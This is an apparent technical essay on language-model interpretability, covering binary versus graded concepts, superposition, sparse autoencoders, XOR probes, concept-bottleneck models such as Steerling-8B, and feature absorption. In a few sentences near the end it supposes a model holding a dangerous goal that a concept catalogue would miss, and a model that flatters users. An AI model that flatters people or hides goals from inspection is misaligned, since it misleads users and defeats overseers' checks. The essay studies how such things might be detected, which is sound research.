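The best argument for binary concepts is that they are easy to compute with. If $x$ and $y$ are both 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute "$x$ and $y$":

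$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

The result is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting it from $x+y$ gives "$x$ or $y$", and $1-x$ gives "not $x$". A network can combine these to evaluate any logical formula exactly.

Graded inputs make the output harder to interpret. For example, joining two inputs of 0.7 with "and" gives 0.4. If the inputs are probabilities, 0.4 is the lowest possible probability that both concepts apply, but the actual probability would be 0.49 if the concepts were independent. If the inputs are intensities, as in a text that is fairly formal and fairly friendly, it is unclear what 0.4 should mean. The output also falls as more graded inputs are joined. Inputs of 0.9 give 0.8 for two of them, 0.6 for four and 0 for ten, whereas any number of inputs of 1 still gives 1.

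Bits also make it possible to correct errors. If 0 and 1 are the only legitimate values, a reading of 0.9 must be a 1 with some noise, and two neurons can clean it up:

$$g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac14\big)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac34\big)$$

Rounding sets readings of 0.25 or less to 0 and readings of 0.75 or more to 1. For a binary concept, this removes small errors, which is also why digital recordings can be copied repeatedly without getting worse the way tapes do. For a graded concept, 0.9 might be the right value, and rounding it would destroy information.

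### More conjunctions than neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses these properties to show that a network can compute far more conjunctions than it has neurons. A thousand concepts form 499,500 pairs, and the obvious method needs one neuron for each pair. The researchers instead connect each neuron to a random selection of concepts and give it an offset of −1, so that it is active when at least two of its concepts are on. To read off "royal and female", they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both concepts.

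Suppose there are twenty such neurons. If a text is about a queen and no other concept applies, each neuron outputs 1, so their average is 1. If the text is royal and French but not about a woman, a neuron is active only if it is also connected to "French". If one of the twenty has that connection, the average is 0.05 instead of 0. The method depends on few concepts being on at once, because otherwise other combinations of concepts would activate most of the neurons even when the text isn't about a queen.

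Using concepts in further logic also requires more than a threshold. Under Xiong's rule, a concept counts as present whenever its reading is high enough, even if the reading is 0.51 when the concept is present and 0.49 when it is absent. Hänni and colleagues prove that when the margin can be this small, there may be no layer of neurons whose output lets a threshold separate the case where both concepts are present from the other cases. They therefore require every reading to be within a small error $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. This is a practical reason to check whether a concept's readings form two well-separated peaks, since a concept with such readings can be used in further logic.

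For a fixed number of active concepts, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of concepts, but that power is high. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor is about 25 billion for a million concepts. The formula divides this factor by $\varepsilon^2$, so if its unknown constant is 1, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives a total of 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed with one neuron per pair. The theorem describes what happens for extremely large concept sets and can't be used to estimate the size of a real model.

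For longer computations, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers of logic with layers that clean up the readings. They argue that a network $d$ neurons wide can then imitate a logical circuit roughly $d^{1.5}$ wide, except on a negligible share of inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that the argument is only a proof sketch. They also describe a limit that Adler and Shavit proved in 2024. A layer can store a number of binary concepts that grows exponentially with its width $m$, but it can compute far fewer new ones. If one network design, with fixed depth and precision, must be able to compute any chosen list of conjunctions, the list can have at most about $m^2/\log m$ entries.

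The evidence that trained networks work this way is thin. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small trained network that shares its neurons much as Hänni and colleagues propose. According to Shi and colleagues, each function it computes uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve functions. The network learned this solution only when training penalised large errors more heavily than the ordinary squared error does. With squared error, it handled only half the inputs. Its inputs were continuous, and the functions were ReLUs instead of conjunctions. Networks can evidently share neurons without binary concepts, so finding such sharing in a language model would not show that its concepts are binary.

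Probes also cannot settle whether on and off is enough. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear probe can read every pairwise conjunction from a wide enough layer with random weights, so finding a direction for "royal and female" reveals little about what training produced. In 2023, Heimersheim and Mendel found more relevant evidence in GPT-2 small, where small changes to an activation vector often left the output almost unchanged. Error correction would have this effect, though Hänni and colleagues consider the result only weak evidence of it.

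### How far active units are above their thresholds

If concepts are on or off, we might also expect few readings near the boundary. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured this for a sparse autoencoder at layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Its units use JumpReLU, which outputs zero until the input reaches a learned threshold and the full input above it. Karne ran 3,600 short English, Serbian and Russian texts through the model and examined the units active at the last token, about 22 per text. The median active unit was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of their thresholds.

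So a little noise would rarely switch an active unit off, which supports Karne's decision to ignore strengths and record only which units are on. The on/off pattern also preserves a good deal of meaning. Averaged over the model's layers, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their active units, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

The figures do not show that active units take a single value. The 95th percentile of the activations was nearly six times the 5th, although part of this spread comes from differences between units. The figures also do not show a gap just above the threshold. If activations tailed off exponentially from the threshold and had the observed median, about 10% of them would lie within 10% of the threshold, which is close to what Karne found. If "on" activations formed a separate peak, fewer should lie that close to the threshold. JumpReLU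 itself creates the jump from zero to the threshold.

### Categories and circles

Many concepts have more than two values, but binary variables can still represent some of them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature with several dimensions reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never occur together, as dog breeds might be. A set with one binary variable per breed, only one of which is on at a time, records the breed without losing information.

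Park and colleagues' later work on categories gives a similar result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that language models encode categorical concepts as polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as triangles and pyramids. If "mammal", "bird" and "fish" are the corners of a triangle, three binary variables can rebuild it exactly, each adding the vector for one corner.

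But exactly one of these variables must be on, so with three of them, only three of the eight assignments describe an animal. Turning "bird" off means turning another variable on, so no counterfactual pair differs in only one variable. Using fewer variables distorts the similarities between classes. Two variables could encode mammals as (0, 0), birds as (0, 1) and fish as (1, 0), but then birds and fish would differ in both variables and each would differ from mammals in only one, as if birds were more similar to mammals than to fish.

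Days of the week are a harder case. Engels and colleagues grouped the units of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, then examined the hidden states reconstructed from each group alone. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days in a circle and another arranged the months in a circle. A circle's two coordinates are not independent, because one nearly determines the other, and both are usually nonzero. By their measures, the days group was less reducible than a typical group.

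Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to solve problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. If the starting day has the angle $a$ and the interval has the angle $b$, the horizontal coordinate of the answer is

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b,$$

and the vertical coordinate takes two more products. Four multiplications are therefore enough for any day and any interval. With one binary variable for each of seven days and seven intervals, the answer takes 49 conjunctions, one for each combination. The bits have an advantage too, since a ReLU network computes conjunctions exactly but can only approximate multiplication. What they lose is the order of the week. With one variable per day, Monday is as different from Tuesday as it is from Thursday, whereas the circle in Mistral 7B even respects the continuity of time between days.

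Temperature and age are continuous. Rajendran, who helped develop the binary latent variable model, also worked on a 2024 theory that allows for such concepts. In that theory, a concept fixes the value of one or more linear combinations of the underlying variables. Each value can be any number, and examples of the concept may scatter around it, so the concept's boundary can be fuzzy.

### Concepts as curves and surfaces

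Bhalla and colleagues propose a model that covers all these cases. Each concept has its own manifold, a smooth curve or surface in the space of hidden states, and each active concept contributes one point from it:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active concepts, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into the space. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to directions with graded strengths. The binary picture has only a single point for each concept.

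Researchers filled templates such as "They are {age} years old." with different values and recorded the hidden states at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B to see what shapes the states formed. Ages and temperatures formed lines, days a circle, years a helix and colours a bowl-like surface. They then moved hidden states along these shapes in small steps. For temperature, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the position along the shape, although gradually changing how strongly it represents each of a few separate values could look much the same.

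A sparse autoencoder can represent such a shape in two ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, the same few units represent the whole manifold, and their strengths vary with the position on it. Suppose the manifold fits in a flat space of $k$ dimensions and the directions of $k$ units span that space. If the autoencoder's directions overlap little, with cosines below $1/(2k-1)$, and the reconstruction error is small, an ideal sparse decoder will capture the manifold. For a circle, $k$ is 2 and the limit is 1/3. This theorem does not guarantee that a trained encoder will do as well as the ideal decoder.

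The alternative is tiling, in which different units cover different stretches of the manifold. Binary units can only tile, because capture needs strengths that vary continuously. A set of $k$ binary units can produce at most $2^k$ points, so two units could mark four points on a circle.

Bhalla and colleagues first trained graded autoencoders on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when about four units could be active at once. With fewer, they spread each manifold over unrelated groups of units, and with more, they used many redundant units. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of graded autoencoder on Llama's hidden states. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstructions kept improving as they added units well beyond each manifold's dimension, and individual units responded to limited stretches of a manifold. Some units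 specialised in particular days of the week. For years, most autoencoders had some units that responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. So even autoencoders that could have used continuous strengths divided these concepts into pieces, though a unit's response typically rose and fell smoothly across its piece.

To work out which units belonged to the same manifold, the researchers discarded the strengths. They wrote $s_i=1$ if unit $i$ was on and $s_i=-1$ if it was off, and fitted

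$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each unit is on. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two units tend to be on together, and a negative $J_{ij}$ means that they exclude each other, as the tiles of a manifold do. This is an Ising model, which is a kind of Markov random field. Jiang and colleagues also use a Markov random field to connect binary concepts.

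When tested on three units each for colours, days and temperature, these links grouped the units correctly, whereas the similarity of the units' directions did not. The on/off pattern of many units therefore retains information about a manifold that no single unit has. The method also found an unexpected group of units that tracked degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping unreliable because many units respond to more than one thing.

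### Several bits for one quantity

Enough binary units can approximate a continuous concept to any desired precision. For points spread evenly around a circle, three binary units that are each on over one arc recover 68% of the variance, seven recover 93%, and 24 recover 99.4%, while two continuous numbers recover all of it.

The number of binary variables multiplies when a concept has more dimensions. With one variable for each combination, 24 hues and ten levels of lightness take 240. Separate variables for hue and lightness would take only 34, but this works only if their vectors add, which they may not do on the colour surface. If lightness runs along the axis of the bowl, the ring of hues widens towards the rim, so "blue" would have to add a longer vector at some levels of lightness than at others.

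As with the strengths of praise, the most compact code is not the most meaningful. The table compares four ways of recording, to the nearest degree, a temperature between 0 and 127 degrees.

| Code | Bits | Bits that change between 63 and 64 | Meaning of one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per temperature | 128 | 2 | "it is 64 degrees" |
| One bit per threshold | 127 | 1 | "it is at least 64 degrees" |
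| Tens and last digit | 23 | 2 | "it is in the sixties" |
| Powers of two | 7 | 7 | "the number is odd" |

In the shortest code, one extra degree can change all seven bits, and an error in the largest bit shifts the temperature by 64 degrees. With thresholds, similar temperatures always have similar codes, and a network can combine the bits logically, for example to compute "at least 90 degrees and humid" exactly. But thresholds don't suit values that repeat in a cycle. If six thresholds encoded the days of the week, all six bits would change between Sunday and Monday. The code with tens and last digits resembles the units that Bhalla and colleagues found for years, perhaps because people write years in digits.

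Thresholds would also help with the bracket channel in Gao and colleagues' model. Two bits, "inside a list" and "inside a nested list", could replace its three levels, and the model's later threshold already computes the second. The bits would still not explain why the model makes mistakes on long lists. An attention key that grows along the text would take more bits to replace. Most of these models read up to 256 tokens, so a key with eight levels would make 32 neighbouring tokens look equally recent, and distinguishing every position would take 255 thresholds.

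## Choose which concepts the set should contain

The four codes for temperature record the same information with different yes-or-no questions, so even where bits are enough, someone has to choose the questions. Jiang and colleagues' formal model assumes a set of "all relevant concepts of interest for language modeling" but gives no rule for deciding which concepts are relevant. Their experiments on LLaMA-2 reused Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) formally defines human-interpretable concepts and studies the conditions for recovering them from data, but a recoverable concept can still be useless for a given purpose.

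### Names, mechanisms and predictions

The obvious candidates are concepts that people already name, because people use these concepts in their questions about a model. A bank that has to show that its model ignores an applicant's religion needs a variable for religion, and it is useful to know if none can be found in the hidden states. A named concept also has a meaning that doesn't depend on the model, so people can label examples of it, notice errors and compare models. The risk is that the model uses different concepts, as the Othello model did with "my stone" and "your stone" instead of black and white.

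Someone who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour has reason to prefer the concepts that the model uses. Gao and colleagues predicted their model's errors on long nested lists because they knew how it counted brackets. But it is hard to establish which concepts a model uses. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, points out in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* that activations can be split into directions in infinitely many ways, and that no ground truth favours one of them. Interventions can rule out candidate concepts, but only those that someone has already thought of.

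A third approach is to accept any set that is sufficient to predict the next token. This requires neither a vocabulary of approved concepts nor a theory of the network's mechanism. It also provides a test of completeness, which the other two approaches lack. If the next token can be predicted better from the full text than from the concept values, the set is incomplete.

### Two bits, many pairs of questions

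Write $c(x)$ for the values that a concept set gives to the context $x$. The set is sufficient if

$$p(y \mid c(x)) = p(y \mid x)$$

for every context $x$ and every token $y$. Suppose the next token is always "king", "queen", "man" or "woman", each equally often, and the text always settles which. Picking one of four equally likely tokens takes 2 bits of information. Royalty supplies one bit, since it leaves two tokens, and gender supplies the other. The set is therefore sufficient, but so are others:

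| Token | Royal? | Female? | Longer than four letters? | Exactly one of royal and female? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | yes | no | no | yes |
| queen | yes | yes | yes | no |
| man | no | no | no | no |
| woman | no | yes | yes | yes |

Length has the same values as gender in every row, so royalty and length also identify the token. More data would show that this is a coincidence. For example, "prince" is male and has six letters, so if it were added to the vocabulary, it would have the same values for royalty and length as "queen".

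The last column is the XOR, or "exclusive or", of royalty and gender, and more data would not rule it out. If you know royalty, you can work out the XOR from gender and gender from the XOR, so royalty and the XOR carry the same information about any text as royalty and gender. The number of such alternatives grows rapidly with the size of the set. If we ignore the order of the questions and count a question and its opposite as one, four tokens have three sufficient pairs of questions, eight tokens have 840 sufficient triples, and sixteen tokens have more than 54 billion sufficient sets of four.

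We cannot choose between these sets by prediction alone, but we can if we add a rule about how to record the values. Suppose we record each concept only as yes, no or open, as in Jiang and colleagues' model. "She is a" then settles gender and leaves royalty open. If the set contains royalty and the XOR instead, both values are open, just as they are for "I met a", and we lose the information that the person is female, which favours gender. A text about a guest who is "either a king or an ordinary woman" favours the XOR, because it settles the XOR and leaves gender open. Sentences like "She is a" are far more common, which is a good reason to prefer gender, though this preference depends on the texts and the recording rule.

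Sufficiency also doesn't limit the size of the set. A set with one question per token ("Is the next token 'king'?") is sufficient for any vocabulary but explains nothing. A set that is sufficient for the next token can also omit information the model is storing for later. For example, when the next word is "the" in both good and bad reviews, sentiment doesn't help predict it, so a sufficient set can leave sentiment out even if the model uses it later.

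### XORs of unrelated concepts

The hidden states could rule out the XOR of royalty and gender if they contained only a direction for each. The four kinds of text would then lie at the corners of a square, with the XOR true at two opposite corners. A straight line can separate one corner from the other three, which is enough for "and" and "or", but it cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. A linear probe would therefore get at most three of the four corners right, or 75%. If a probe does better, the model must have stored more than those two directions.

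Rohin Shah, a co-author of a Google DeepMind paper on probing, suggested in an online discussion that language models often store the XOR of two features, even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to refute this. Marks used true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", along with their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes trained on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 hidden states at the final full stop could detect whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and, almost perfectly, the XOR of the two. The same happened with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed", and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

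The result was alarming for two reasons. First, if models store the XOR of any two concepts they store, they should also store XORs of XORs, and twenty concepts have more than a million of these. Second, probes should fail on new kinds of text. Suppose we train a truth probe only on statements that begin with "Alice:". There, "true" always has the same value as "exactly one of true and begins with Bob", so the training data don't distinguish the two. On statements that begin with "Bob:", they have opposite values. If their directions were equally strong, the probe would mix them equally and do no better than chance on the "Bob" statements. Yet Marks's truth probe, trained on "Alice" statements, worked well on "Bob" statements.

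XORs could be there by accident. One commenter on Marks's post suggested that a model computes one concept slightly differently when another is present, for instance because both rely on the same attention heads. Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the disturbance when both concepts are on:

$$h = a\,u + b\,v + \varepsilon\,ab\,w$$

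A probe with weights $u + v - \tfrac{2}{\varepsilon}w$ then gives $a + b - 2ab$, which is 1 when exactly one concept is on and 0 otherwise. This works however small the disturbance is, as long as it is consistent, but a small disturbance requires a large weight on $w$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that weight is $-20$.

Randomness alone doesn't seem to make XORs readable. When Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but scored at most 75% on their XOR. Some control probes scored below 50%, which readers traced to training and test statements that were not independent, and Marks ran a further check on 10,000 new inputs. Another commenter passed artificial on/off vectors through random networks and found that XORs were readable only if the input contained many copies of each concept, as hidden states may well do. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, that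 a probe adds up weak signals from many useful concepts that happen to correlate with the XOR.

XORs could also be there because they are useful. With directions for two concepts and their XOR, a later layer can read off any logical function of the two. The functions that later layers will need can't be determined in early layers, so a model might compute many combinations early and leave most of them unused. If so, another commenter argued, training that pushes a model towards sparsity should remove the unused ones. An XOR with negation has a clear use, but it is much harder to think of one for the XOR of "true" and "banana". A statement such as "Paris is not in Australia" is true if either the city belongs to the country or the statement is negated, but not both, so truth is itself an XOR. We could equally call truth basic and define "the city belongs to the country" as the XOR of truth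 and negation. The early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues may have found "belongs to the country" instead of truth.

Ordinary concepts may still be distinguishable from their XORs because they are stronger. Marks ranked the directions in the hidden states by how much the data varied along them. "Not" showed up in the first direction and "Alice" in the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth on. A probe that penalises large weights will therefore tend to favour the ordinary concept.

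Later evidence is mixed. One reader combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes got over 90% accuracy on each concept but at most 75% on their XOR, which is what a probe for "or" would get, though the reader had low confidence in this result. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks with 100 on/off inputs, three of them on at a time, to compute "and" for all 4,950 pairs. Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for every input, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, so every neuron contributed to every output. In a simplified calculation that ignores interference from other inputs, the XOR of two inputs can be read from the same neurons, although the networks were not trained to compute XORs. The largest weight needed is about 13, compared with 4 for reading a single input. The read-out looked similar when Newgas froze the first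 layer at random values, which supports the explanation that XORs are readable by accident, at least in a network this simple.

A linear probe may find both gender and its XOR with royalty, so probing can't show which one belongs in the set. The strength of a direction is better evidence. The most direct evidence would come from changing only the XOR and checking whether the output changes, but Marks's experiments only read the hidden states.

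### A hundred Wikipedia categories

In practice, researchers combine the three criteria. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) use statistics to choose among named concepts. The concepts come from the category graph of English Wikipedia, which serves as an ontology, a map of which concepts fall under which others. They run each category's name through the model and scale its hidden state to length 1 to get a vector $\hat c$. The variance of $\hat c\cdot h$ over a collection of texts measures how well the category distinguishes those texts. The search starts at the top of the graph and adds a subcategory if its variance exceeds its parent's by more than a threshold. It expands the most promising categories first, lowers the threshold when it runs out of candidates, and stops at 100 concepts.

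The concept layer then replaces each hidden state $h$ with

$$\hat h = M^{+}M h,$$

where the rows of $M$ are the 100 concept vectors and $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which turns concept readings back into a hidden state. The readings are graded, not binary. After inserting the layer, Bidusa and Markovitch briefly retrained the later layers to imitate the original model. They left the earlier layers alone, because changing them would have changed the meaning of the concept vectors.

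They tested this on a six-layer sentence encoder whose hidden states have 384 dimensions. Classifiers trained on the altered models sorted news articles, Yelp reviews and encyclopedia entries with accuracies within 0.35 percentage points of the original model's. When the researchers instead reused the classifiers trained on the original model, accuracy fell by up to 3.1 points on Yelp and by less than one point on the other two datasets.

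The names explain less of this than the accuracies suggest. The Yelp task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and the 100 categories chosen for it include "Sugar museums", "Potato museums", "Antarctica" and "Veto", but none that means good or bad. Vectors with unrelated names must therefore be preserving information about sentiment. This is possible because the choice of concept vectors affects $\hat h$ only through the space they span. If the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), the layer preserves the first two coordinates and deletes the third, and any two vectors that span that plane would do the same. All eight altered models used selected categories, so we don't know how well 100 random directions would have done.

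The selection rule treats each category separately, so it admits near-duplicates. The list for news contains both "Sport by year" and "Sports by year", and both "Sport by decade" and "Sports by decade". The rule also favours common concepts. A yes-or-no concept present in a share $p$ of texts has a variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times larger for a concept in half the texts than for one in 1%.

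Concept names matter for interventions, which scale down the reading of one chosen concept. Reducing "Economy" changed the classification of some restaurant reviews from negative to positive, including one that complained about a $7.25 margarita. Bidusa and Markovitch present this as a proof of concept. A few examples aren't enough to tell how many reviews that don't mention price also changed classification.

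### A model built around its concepts

If we can't tell which concepts an ordinary model uses, we can train a model to use concepts we choose. Guide Labs did this with *Steerling-8B*, a model of 8 billion parameters that it released in 2026. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of only predicting the next one. To get its concepts, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues tagged millions of documents with free-form labels, merged hundreds of millions of tags into just over 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

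Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe how predictions pass through the concepts. For each token, the model computes a probability $k_i$ that named concept $i$ is present, and a probability $u_j$ for each of a larger number of unnamed concepts. It then throws away the original hidden state and builds a new one:

$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j$$

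$K_i$ and $U_j$ are learned vectors, one per concept. Only $\bar h$ reaches the final step, so named concept $i$ adds exactly $k_i\,K_i\cdot g(y)$ to the score of token $y$. Setting $k_i$ to zero removes that contribution. Each concept is formally binary, but the sum uses the probability that it is present, so its value can lie between 0 and 1.

The labels apply to chunks of text, not to single tokens. If $p_t$ is the probability of a concept at token $t$, training compares the label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

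$$P = 1-\prod_t (1-p_t)$$

Ten tokens with a score of 0.2 each give their chunk a score of 0.89, so a chunk can match its label even if no single token clearly has the concept. Three other terms in the loss reward good token predictions, discourage the unnamed concepts from repeating what the named ones cover, and train them to supply what the named ones leave out.

The concept module takes up 4% of the parameters. In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, including it reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as models grew. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

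However, the named concepts were far from sufficient on their own. The released model has about 33,000 of them, about 100,000 concepts discovered by the model, and a residual for the remainder. Guide Labs report that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to token scores. That figure covers both named and discovered concepts, so the named ones' share could be much smaller. Removing the residual had little effect on several benchmarks.

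A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises a different doubt, that training a model's internal values to match labels could make it look interpretable without the labelled concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this, because the scores are sums of the concepts' contributions, so editing a concept changes them. But it doesn't guarantee that a variable labelled "legal" carries only legal content. If its value were 0.90 in contracts about houses and 0.95 in contracts about cars, the final step could use the difference, and small differences across tens of thousands of concepts could carry a great deal of information. Rounding the named values to 0 or 1 and measuring how much prediction worsens would show how much the model relies on these differences.

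### Statements that help to rebuild a text

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to choosing concepts by sufficiency, though for whole texts instead of hidden states. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and generates yes-or-no statements that distinguish it from them. The researchers group similar statements, keep one from each group, and use GPT-4o to label which texts each statement is true of. Llama 3.1 8B then assigns a probability to each text, given the statements that are true of it.

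The method measures success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In the example with "king" and "queen", perplexity is 4 with no concepts, 2 with royalty alone, and 1 with royalty and gender. At each step, the method adds the statement that lowers average perplexity most. It stops when no statement lowers it further or the set reaches a chosen size, 50 in most of the experiments. On collections of reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries with known categories, the statements matched the categories better than those GPT-4o produced when simply asked for 50.

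Bravansky and colleagues also used the statements to predict which of two replies people prefer, in one dataset of machine-written replies (HH-RLHF) and one of human-written replies (SHP). They compared the statements with 14 features that experts had written for this purpose.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 from experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| Best 5 automatic | 63.6% | 61.9% |
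| Best 14 automatic | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Best 50 automatic | 68.1% | 67.9% |

The automatic features needed no human input, but on machine-written replies even 50 of them performed slightly worse than the experts' 14. GPT-4 rated every reply in this test from 1 to 10 on each feature, so the results are better evidence about which concepts to choose than about whether yes-or-no values are enough.

The method drops any statement that is true of fewer than 5% of the texts, which removes rare patterns that may be important. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that this reduced variety somewhat in another experiment, and they acknowledge that yes-or-no statements don't suit numerical qualities or hierarchies. Adding one statement at a time can also miss statements that are useful only in combination. If a word depended only on the XOR of two statements, neither would lower the perplexity by itself,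 and the search could stop before trying them together.

The many equivalent sets cause less trouble here than the theory suggests, because GPT-4o was trained on human text and would hardly ever propose a concept like "exactly one of royal and female". The candidates are therefore limited to things people say before prediction is used to choose among them.

### Doubts about any catalogue

Some interpretability researchers, including some who work on sparse autoencoders, doubt that any list of concepts, however long, could describe a model completely. They accept that models store many concepts as directions, but they object to the further assumption that everything a model does can be reduced to variables that each have a clear meaning on their own.

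A program that repeats a step ten times and keeps count has a counter that matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who tried to interpret the counter from the texts that activate it would probably fail, because it makes sense only to a person who understands the loop. A variable can also play different roles in different parts of a network. A unit that tracks whether a noun is singular or plural in one circuit may seem to track something much narrower to people who inspect the texts that activate it most strongly.

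Other knowledge may not be stored as a variable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the first led to better positions on average. It must record which move it chose, but it need not record why. Likewise, bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal. This matters for safety because listing all of a model's concepts and checking them for dangerous goals would miss a goal that exists only in how the model's parts work together.

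Widening the set answers part of the objection. A binary concept variable does not have to describe the text, so a few bits could record a counter. The chess example is harder to answer. Whatever affects the next token must pass through the final hidden state, so the result of a tacit computation will be visible there. But one bit for the chosen move is then enough to predict the output, and that bit does not show how the program chose the move. A concept set can therefore fully describe what the model will do next and still leave out nearly all of the computation. This is not a problem for many purposes. Finding a worrying concept is enough to show that the model stores it, though guaranteeing that the model has no dangerous goals would require a complete catalogue of its concepts.

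### "Kill" and "humans"

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that even a complete list of active concepts would leave out what matters most. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The list also would not show the model's attitude to the proposition. A model that represents a war might believe that one has broken out, assign a probability to it, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes, and people constantly use them to explain one another's behaviour.

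A sparse autoencoder's concept values are open to this objection, because "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" could activate the same concepts. A variable for negation would not help much, because "Feed the dogs but don't feed the cats" and "Feed the cats but don't feed the dogs" both contain one negation. Adding a variable for each proposition works for a small world. For example, probes read propositions such as "there is a black tile on e4" from the Othello model's hidden state, and changing that state accordingly changed the model's moves. But 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs already give 100 million propositions of the form "the dog bit the man". Chalmers rules out a separate unit for every proposition.

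A better reply is to build propositions out of concepts. Chalmers describes work from 2024 in which Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a text and another to find countries. A third probe detected which name went with which country, using a part of the hidden state where the vectors of linked concepts have similar values. Together, the probes could identify that Greg lives in Italy. The concept set can stay short because a separate record of the links replaces millions of extra variables. So far the method covers a few fixed kinds of sentence, and Chalmers considers it only suggestive.

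Attitudes have proved harder to identify, because probes and autoencoders mostly show what a model registers about its text, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals. For example, a unit labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters the user, but a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering them. Chalmers thinks some units might stand for attitudes, which a model could link to propositions as it links Greg to Italy.

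Chalmers argues that we can look for beliefs and goals in a language model without assuming it has a mind, because the project needs only a thinner notion of each. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. Both the reading and the target involve temperature, so a list of active concepts that contained only "temperature" would not distinguish them.

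## Decide how finely to divide the concepts

Someone who has settled on a criterion for choosing concepts still has to decide how finely to divide them. A text about a terrier is also about a dog and about an animal, so the set could contain "animal", "dog", "terrier" or all three.

Keeping "animal", "dog" and "terrier" as separate concepts makes their bits dependent. Every terrier is a dog and every dog is an animal, so only four of the eight assignments to (animal, dog, terrier) are possible: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Turning "dog" off in a text about a terrier means turning "terrier" off too. The three concepts therefore don't meet the condition for Park and colleagues' right angles between concepts, which is that the concepts can vary freely.

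### A "dog" unit that misses terriers

Sparse autoencoders often handle these implications badly. The table shows three ways to encode four texts.

| Text about | Nested: "dog", "terrier" | Split: "terrier", "poodle", "beagle" | Absorbed: "dog", "terrier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a terrier | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| a poodle | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| a beagle | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| a cat | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

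In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces a broad unit, such as "dog", with several narrower ones, such as units for individual breeds. This can be harmless, since anyone who wants "dog" can check whether any of the breed units is on. In feature absorption, the "dog" unit remains but is off for terriers. This is harder to notice, because the unit looks right on nearly every dog text someone might inspect.

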